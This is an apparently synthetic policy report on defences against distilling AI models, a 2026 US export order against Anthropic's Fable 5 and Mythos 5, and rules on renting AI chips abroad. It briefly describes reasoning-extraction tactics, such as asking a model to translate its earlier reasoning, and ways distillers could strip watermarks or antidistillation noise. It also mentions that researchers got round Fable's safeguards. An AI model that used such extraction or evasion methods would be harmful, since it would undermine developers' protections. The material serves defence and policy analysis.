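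Honest developers often edit conversations for ordinary reasons. A program may update the current time in its instructions, delete old reminders or shorten a long conversation to save money. Anthropic offers replacements for most of these edits, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. If a small company misses the change, its product could start returning errors. Removing the reasoning blocks avoids the errors, but Claude may work through the problem again, and the customer pays for the many extra tokens. A customer who switches to an older model partway through a task also loses the newer model's reasoning.

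Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Besides the limits on thinking blocks, these methods include faster bans and a two-stage filter that looks for direct and indirect attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.

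The figure counts reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform, and nobody independent has checked it. It may omit attempts that Anthropic failed to detect, and operators may have moved to other developers. Anthropic also acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. The figure excludes ordinary answers, so a firm could lose 99% of the reasoning it used to collect and still obtain millions of final answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that quantity is a crude measure of distillation's effect, because a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse.

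Developers also have to leave room for distillation that they permit. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that OpenAI, for instance, offers business customers tools for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns against discouraging authorised uses. A filter that judged only the pattern of requests could easily block authorised customers.

### Answers that resist copying

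Researchers have tried to let customers see a model's reasoning while making it less useful for training another model. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from many candidates, each with its own probability. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes those probabilities to favour tokens that would worsen a model trained on them, while trying to keep the original model's final answer correct.

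The method worked on two sets of mathematics problems. In an example from a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the teacher answered 80% of the problems correctly. Students trained on its altered reasoning scored about 45%, compared with 62% without the alteration. The researchers compared the method with ordinary random sampling at the same teacher accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the teacher lost relative to its best setting.

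Honest users would notice some strange text. A solution to a problem about schoolchildren's money could contain unrelated computer code, and someone checking the reasoning might then distrust a correct answer. A distiller could also notice the strange text and write a filter to remove it before training.

A careful distiller would also choose which answers to use. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a contest between a teacher model that must remain useful and a student model that adapts. In the paper's test, the student gives more weight to the examples it can learn most from, so a defence that looks strong against a student that treats every example alike may be weaker in practice. The paper's own defence estimates how valuable an output would be to a student and makes the most valuable ones less likely. This may also make answers less useful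 to honest users, because a clear explanation often helps a person for the same reason it helps a student model.

### Answers that leave a trace

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves before the model chooses each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers shouldn't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Another model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference, which would be evidence that it learned from the watermarked one.

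For example, a model without the pattern should choose about 5,000 favoured tokens in a 10,000-token text. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation is 50 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5). A student that chose 5,300 would be six standard deviations above the expected number, which would almost never happen by chance. Real choices are not fully independent, so an investigator would also need to test models that had never learned from the teacher.

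Even a clear result would not prove that the student's developer had used false accounts, because it could have trained on Claude's text from public websites or bought the text from a data vendor. A distiller could also ask another model to reword the answers, which would weaken the pattern. Making the model slightly favour some words does little harm to honest users, but a stronger pattern is more likely to affect the quality of the text.

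Anthropic's *Release notes* mention a watermark in Claude's text, though text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry it if the customer changes the settings that control randomness. Companies can use watermarks just to identify text written by AI, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic uses one to find distilled models. A watermark would not stop a firm from training on Claude's answers, but it could help Anthropic prove in court that the firm had done so.

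## Government orders and bills on access to models

A developer can sue a reseller or close its account, but it can't fine the reseller or forbid other American companies to supply it. The US government can do both if the law covers what the reseller does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and lawyers disagree about whether it had the power to do so. The dispute is about whether a developer exports anything when it answers a foreign customer's request over the internet.

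### Whether answering a request is an export

When an engineer in Singapore asks Claude to correct a program, the model's weights stay on a server in, say, Virginia, which sends back only the corrected program. Export law could apply to the model's software, its weights, the service or the answer, and it treats each differently.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, so a company that lets a customer abroad download its program has exported it. Releasing technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user.

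The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit export control rules best because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights, like the one in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees. Permanent residents would be exempt because they do not count as foreign persons.

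BIS has long treated remote computing as a service outside the export rules. In its 2009 opinion on computing capacity, it added that the provider is not the exporter of software or technology that its users choose to transfer (DeButts, 2014). Someone later asked BIS about an online shop whose customers run programs in the cloud without downloading them, which is close to what an API customer does. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS consistently held in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export unless the provider transfers technology or source code.

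Despite the 2009 opinion, a provider may not offer its service if it knows that the service will directly assist certain weapons-related activities. BIS counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so a developer with strong evidence that a customer is doing such work can't rely on the opinion.

Commerce could argue that a developer releases its model to everyone who uses it. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and an API customer sees neither the weights nor the code. Commerce might reply that customers can extract the model's abilities by distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

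That comparison helps only with foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. It also assumes that extraction is unlikely, but Anthropic attributes more than 150 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Still, even a successful distiller gets the model's answers, not its weights or code, so "release" seems the wrong word for distillation.

Another theory is that the export rules could cover the model's answers, which do cross the border. The rules define technology to include information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests this could cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. It would not cover a corrected accounting program, so the theory supports filtering dangerous answers better than it supports a ban on all foreign customers. To justify a ban, Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters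 did not work well enough.

Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds its case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and officials can stop access first and examine the technical merits later. That is a good reason to want that power, but it doesn't explain why running Claude remotely should count as an export when running other cloud software does not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly provide it.

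### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026. They are versions of the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

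Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that certain exports need a licence. This avoids the public consultation that a new rule usually requires. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but never one as broad as this, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

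Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Commerce may impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It may also require a licence where an item could reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. These models are reportedly good at cyberattacks, which gives some support to concerns about foreign intelligence services but does little to explain a ban on Canadians.

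Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a briefing by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was necessary. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the order a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that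 the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same results. If so, the order withheld little that China did not already have, at least regarding this weakness. But the finding came from Anthropic's own tests, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

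It is also unclear how far, if at all, the order was about rival states. Some reporting suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account had a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised the issue.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos again, after Commerce had assessed "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The permission, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable.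 On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It also promised to give designated officials early access to its most capable models and to provide computing power for government testing and research. A new filter blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests.

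Commerce kept the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

No court resolved the export question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But it dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

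### Why the nationality test shut everyone out

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from a model that some of them had presumably helped build. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

Ordinary identity checks would not have reliably shown whom the order covered. A passport shows citizenship but not US permanent residence, so an Indian engineer with permanent residence would have appeared to be covered when she was not. A driving licence usually shows neither citizenship nor permanent residence. Anthropic would also have had to check a very large number of people, since it said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions.

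Even a perfect check of Anthropic's own customers would have missed people who used the model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the requirement could cover foreign employees and contractors who used Fable through internal tools or automated agents. For example, a New York bank that had built Fable into its office software would have needed to know the nationality of everyone who used it.

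The test also missed firms that a rule against rival states should cover. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person under the definition that the Harvard Law Review essay describes. On its face, the order therefore required a British hospital to get a licence to use Fable but exempted a Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen group, as long as only Americans in the United States used the subsidiary's account.

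R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* blames export controls themselves, arguing that they work only where there are physical chokepoints and officials can track goods by serial number. But a model that stays on the developer's servers has a chokepoint, and Anthropic used it to cut off access within hours, so the difficulty was telling customers apart.

The list of 26 June was easier to apply because it admitted whole organisations, including their foreign staff, and an employer knows who works for it. A list of excluded companies would have the same advantage and would not affect most customers, though an excluded company could still get access through a shell company or reseller. A list of approved customers is harder to evade this way, but someone must decide which customers to approve.

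### Objections to the government choosing customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day that Mythos partly returned, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

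Developers already choose their customers, and OpenAI turns away applicants to its restricted programmes. A company that OpenAI rejects can try Google, but one that the government leaves off its list may be refused by every American developer. A government may also favour or punish companies for political reasons. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting when the order arrived, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. These facts do not show why Commerce acted, but because it had published no criteria, it had little evidence to rebut the suspicion that its motives were political.

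There is a case for giving officials some say in which firms get access. They may know from intelligence sources that a customer supplies a foreign army, and they lose no revenue by refusing that customer. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Members of both parties in Congress asked for clearer rules. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence decision involves. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

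An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process, which makes it much less voluntary.

Hoefer sets out two standards the government could adopt. It could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. This would keep orders rare, but officials would need detailed, current knowledge of every competing model, including Chinese ones. It could instead restrict any model with a sensitive ability, which is easier to administer but would cover nearly every frontier model. He thinks there is a serious argument for the broader standard, since nobody can withdraw an ability once it has spread. For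 customers in rival states, the narrower standard seems better suited, because a refusal achieves little if the customer can download a model that is just as good.

### Talks, threats and bills on distillation

The US government has treated distillation differently, relying in 2026 on talks, threats and public accusations. In July, Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned them that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official quoted by The Straits Times said the Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. The official also said the US government considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor.

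In a post on X on 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. He limited the threat to covert, industrial-scale distillation that becomes theft, which excludes ordinary distillation and small projects such as the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Theft would be the hardest condition to prove in court, given LawAI's doubts about trade secret claims. But BIS does not need a court judgment to put a company on the Entity List, so Bessent can choose how strictly to apply that condition.

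In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies and warned American suppliers about them, but the accusation carried no penalty. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent's.

Zhou reported that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank cited by S&P Global, BIS had as of mid-July listed no new party at all since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. The trade truce with China may partly explain this, because a new listing could endanger it. Zhou also mentions comments by Sacks suggesting that government action could become less urgent if developers improved their technical defences against distillation.

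The threats may still have had some effect. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training. Companies that planned to ignore the American complaints would have less reason to ask, although they might just want Beijing's backing.

Two proposals in Congress from the autumn of 2026 would restrict the use of Chinese models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on such models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ban models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies.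 Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, according to Zhou.

Neither proposal would stop a Chinese company from using Claude. The distillation provision in the Senate text covers models distilled from Chinese ones, so that a contractor can't sell the Pentagon a renamed copy. A developer would lose the same sales whether it had copied Claude for months or never used an American model, so neither proposal gives it a reason to stop copying.

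### What each measure would do to a reseller abroad

Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur buys access to Claude in its own name and secretly sells it to an AI laboratory in Shenzhen. Anthropic can close the account under its contract terms and might sue. The reseller can then open an account under a different name or buy from another developer. The laboratory may not have broken any contract, because it never made one with Anthropic.

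A licence requirement on the model, like June's, would apply first to Anthropic, which would have to refuse the reseller or seek permission to serve it. If the requirement covered only users in China, the reseller might break US law by passing on access. Both outcomes assume that access to a model counts as an export. The United States would also struggle to collect a fine from a reseller with no American assets.

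An Entity List entry restricts the reseller's suppliers instead, so it needs no cooperation from a Malaysian court. The reseller would lose its legal supply of American chips and controlled software. The listing might not block its access to Claude, because selling access to a listed company is not an export to it if BIS's old opinions on cloud services apply to models. Anthropic would probably refuse to serve the reseller anyway. The owner could also set up a new company, which the listing would not cover while BIS's affiliates rule remains suspended.

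Listing the laboratory would harm it more than listing the reseller would. The laboratory already obtains Claude in secret and could continue to do so, but it would have more trouble buying chips. A listing would therefore punish distillation more than prevent it.

Treasury sanctions do not depend on the export question, because they forbid Americans to do business with the blocked party. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. If the Treasury blocked the reseller, Anthropic could not lawfully serve it or any company at least half owned by it. However, the law behind these sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a lawyer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

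| Measure | Who must obey it | Likely effect on the reseller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The reseller | Loses its account and may face a lawsuit | It can open another account or change developer |
| Licence requirement on the model | Anthropic, and perhaps the reseller | Anthropic refuses it or applies for a licence | Access may not be an export |
| Entity List entry | Anyone supplying it with items under US export rules | Loses American chips and controlled software | May not cover API access or a new company |
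| Treasury sanctions | Americans, including Anthropic and banks | Loses Claude, other American services and American banking | A new company with a hidden owner can escape notice |

Sanctions would hurt the reseller most, but they would also hurt anyone who depended on it. If 50 Malaysian software firms bought their access from that reseller, they would suddenly lose their supplier, even though Anthropic would have been willing to sell to them directly.

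## Applying the same rules to rented computing power

A company that every American developer refuses can still train its own model if it can get enough advanced chips. American export controls stop Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips, but these companies can also rent them in data centres abroad. Until November 2026 the US government did little to prevent this.

### How renting avoided the controls on buying

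A technology group in Shenzhen that wants to import 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs a US licence, and so does its subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement applies to such companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to the group. Engineers in Shenzhen would then upload their data, train the model over the internet and download the weights. The group would have the same model as if it had owned the chips, even though they never left Malaysia.

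Trade patterns suggest that such renting was common. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, so the imports don't measure renting alone.

In May 2025, BIS took the limited step of warning that supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A supplier could still reasonably conclude that training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer raised no such concern.

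In November 2026 BIS went much further and claimed that its rules had partly covered renting since 2023. The 2023 rule restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't mention computing sold as a service. BIS now reads those words to include a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company, meaning one that uses more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recommends speaking to a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

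Nvidia reportedly applies a similar limit, refusing to sell to firms that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Under either test, the owner of 20,000 chips could still rent 9,800 of them, just under half, to a single Chinese group. BIS's older test also seems to depend on there being one main user, so two unrelated Chinese companies renting 30% each might both escape it, though together they would exceed Nvidia's limit.

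### Proposals to identify the customer

In their 2023 proposal for know-your-customer checks on cloud customers, Egan and Heim argued that controls on renting chips can be more precise than controls on selling them, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut it off at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped. The checks would apply only above a threshold chosen to catch frontier development, which the government would adjust as the technology changed. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and others proposed further duties for cloud companies, such as keeping records of large users and helping to verify what they do.

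The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The draft did not ban Chinese customers, although it would have let Commerce restrict particular ones. Commerce had not completed the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on training.

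The Remote Access Security Act would remove the doubt about BIS's authority over rented computing power. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would require less of cloud companies and let them report suspected misuse voluntarily. That would burden honest customers very little. But a provider that earns a third of its income from one suspicious customer would have a strong reason not to report that customer.

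### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

BIS did not wait for Congress. Its interim final rule of 19 November 2026 binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments for 60 days. The rule applies to the supply of chips and servers, not directly to the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows that the data centre will give covered companies more than 12 million TPP.

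The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100 chips legally in 2024 and rents 500 of them to the Shenzhen group. If the group asks for 300 more, the operator itself must obtain a licence before agreeing, because the total would exceed the threshold. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Malaysia, even though nobody moves them. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original import.

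The National Law Review explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this later duty and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. A single weak check can make these records unreliable, since Nvidia may rely on a server maker, which relies on the data centre, which relies on what a reseller wrote on a form.

The 90-day period for operators already above the threshold ends on 17 February 2027. BIS reviews applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The threat of losing future supplies matters more to a growing business than to one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

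The licence requirement applies to exporting, re-exporting or transferring chips abroad, so it does not seem to stop the Shenzhen group from renting chips in Ohio. The 2024 draft would at least have required the Ohio operator to find out who the group was.

### What the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A covered customer could therefore rent up to 757 H100s without passing the threshold of 12 million. The limit is lower for newer chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The customer could rent about 333 of those.

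A group with 757 H100s could still train a serious model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with about the same computing power but slower links between chips. The same training run on 757 H800s would take about 3,680 hours, or five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and a developer that had to run many of them would need much longer.

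The limit would be more of an obstacle to training frontier models. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure in China's proposed export criteria. A customer under the threshold could fine-tune open models, distil another developer's model or copy an earlier generation, but it could not train a very large new model quickly enough to be useful.

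The threshold also measures capacity at one moment, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed it, even though it would use at most 168,000 chip-hours. Another could rent 700 for a year, use more than 6 million chip-hours and stay below it. A limit on total computing over a year would catch the second customer, but someone would have to keep a running count.

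### Splitting the order

The Shenzhen group can't avoid the rule by splitting an order between two buildings that work as one. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's account of the rule doesn't mention adding up capacity across data centres that are not linked, so the group could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 in total.

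Those chips would be less useful than 7,000 in one place. Chips training a large model constantly exchange updates, and ordinary internet connections between distant sites are slow. Researchers have trained smaller models across distant sites by exchanging updates less often. If the group did the same, the ten sites might become linked, but an operator that didn't know about the other nine would have no reason to apply for a licence. Slow connections also wouldn't hinder work that divides easily, such as answering customers' requests, testing many small models or generating training examples.

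It is less clear whether BIS adds up the capacity of unrelated customers. WilmerHale describes a count of the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests one total for all of them, but Katten advises operators to track each customer group's capacity, which suggests a separate limit for each. Using the single total is safer for operators. The table shows how much the answer matters, assuming every chip is an H100.

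| Arrangement | TPP | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One Shenzhen group rents 757 chips at one site | 11.98 million | Below the threshold |
| The group rents 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.67 million | Licence needed |
| The group rents 700 chips at each of ten unlinked sites | 11.08 million per site | Apparently below the threshold |
| Four unrelated Chinese companies rent 200 chips each at one site | 12.67 million | Licence needed if BIS combines customers |
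| A Singapore reseller rents 2,000 chips and passes 800 to the group | 12.67 million for the group | Licence needed if the supplier or operator knows |

### Hidden owners and customers' customers

Katten lists 24 countries under a US arms embargo, among them Haiti and Zimbabwe as well as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule's test of headquarters or ultimate parent sets no ownership percentage, so it depends more on which company heads a corporate group than on how many shares each owner holds. For example, a Dutch firm that is 49% owned by a Chinese company may have no Chinese ultimate parent.

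BIS still expects the supplier's records to show whether the data centre's customers are "directly or indirectly owned or controlled" by people or companies from the covered countries. The 49% stake would appear in those records even if it didn't create a licence requirement by itself. Jones Day goes further and describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in those countries own or control. The difference matters for a Singapore firm owned solely by a private individual in Beijing, because that firm has no parent company.

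A nominee can defeat this test in the same way it can defeat a model developer's ownership check. The rule partly addresses this by again counting awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If a three-month-old company with no visible business wants 2,000 chips and won't name its investors, the supplier can't simply accept its silence, though a well-prepared nominee will have an answer ready.

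The new BIS rule also covers access through intermediaries, if the amount of computing power is large enough and the supplier or operator knows about it. Alibaba reportedly used computing power at a Malaysian data centre through an intermediary. Katten says the rule also applies to a customer that trains a model for a covered company or provides one to it. Without that provision, a Singapore software firm could rent 2,000 chips in its own name, train a model to the Shenzhen group's instructions and send it the weights.

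The wording on providing models could also affect American developers that still sell to Chinese groups' subsidiaries. Suppose OpenAI served Tencent's subsidiary from chips in a Singapore data centre. If answering requests through an API counts as providing a model, the data centre might need a licence once enough capacity served that customer. A developer that serves thousands of customers from the same chips would find it hard to work out how much capacity each one used. If BIS interpreted the wording this way, a rule about chips would restrict access to models without settling whether that access is itself an export. The developer could probably avoid the problem by serving the subsidiary from the United States.

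### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, who pays, and which network addresses the customer's staff log in from. It can also measure electricity use and the traffic between chips. Training a large model usually keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy together for days or weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls over the day as people use it. The company can therefore often guess whether a customer is training a model or running one.

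A cloud provider usually can't tell what a customer's model is for. A customer that rents whole machines can encrypt its data, and the contract may forbid the provider to look at it. The provider would see much the same pattern of activity whether the customer was training a model for hospitals or for an army, and it couldn't tell from the traffic that the training examples had come from Claude. It could inspect the customer's files, but few banks or drug companies would rent from a provider that did.

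This makes the rule's main exclusion hard to check. Capacity used only for a commercial recommender system, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products or content, needs no licence. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much capacity it gets and what checks the supplier made. But a video company could rent 5,000 chips to choose which clips people see, then use some of them at night to train a model that generates clips. The second use would lose the exclusion, but the supplier might not notice it because recommender systems need training too.

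Katten also found a conflict in BIS's text. The rule excludes recommender systems, but its introduction suggests that operators serving them may continue for only 90 days without a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

Resellers make it even harder to identify who is using the chips. If a data centre operator rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore company that divides them among 40 clients, the operator may see only the Singapore company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to information about their customers' customers. Katten suggests that new contracts should forbid resale to covered companies and let the operator audit, suspend or end the service. An honest reseller could agree to this, but it might worry about showing its client list to an operator that would like to sell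 to those clients directly.

Governments can collect some information that operators have no reason to volunteer. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. At up to 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, far more than a site would need for the few dozen chips it might claim to run. Data on imports and power use would not show who was renting the chips.

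### The five countries with extra licensing

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. A supplier now needs a licence to send a Malaysian university 100 chips for medical research, even though the order is far below the threshold and the university has no Chinese customers. BIS reviews each application individually and considers how well the country enforces export rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an additional requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved parties.

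Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if their supplier reports each transaction to BIS. The monthly reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian rival. The exemption doesn't apply to the separate rule on data centres that serve covered companies, so the American company can't use it to rent 800 of those chips to the Shenzhen group.

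BIS may add more countries. It also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and tighter licensing among the possible consequences. The prospect of such measures gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate, but they may also penalize honest Malaysian companies for what a few operators did.

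Part of the rule covers chips that companies design themselves, because a group that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips might order its own from a foreign factory. BIS has made it harder for designers without its approval to have advanced chips made. Holland & Knight says this will immediately disrupt some designers in Israel, although the rule is mainly about another country.

### Objections from industry

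WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, given the agency's earlier advice on computing capacity. BIS can answer that it still regulates only the use of exported hardware, and that export controls have long depended on what a buyer does with an item. That answer is fairly strong for chips a supplier has yet to ship, but weaker for an operator that bought its chips years ago and signs a new customer, because calling this a transfer stretches the word's ordinary meaning.

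Companies that relied on the old advice have a better complaint. If renting to Chinese companies had been illegal in some cases since 2023, BIS could have told them before they built data centres for that purpose. National Law Review mocks the claim that some of these rentals were already illegal, calling it a conjuring trick. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is hard to reconcile with its position that those controls already covered the main case.

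Some companies will also object that the threshold is too low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated more than twice as much computing power as a small order that could be exported without a licence. But that allowance covered ordinary buyers, while this threshold applies only to capacity for companies from embargoed countries. Since 757 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in five months, a much higher limit would do little to restrain a capable developer. A fixed threshold will still become too lenient as better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold would handle this better, though it would make long contracts riskier for operators.

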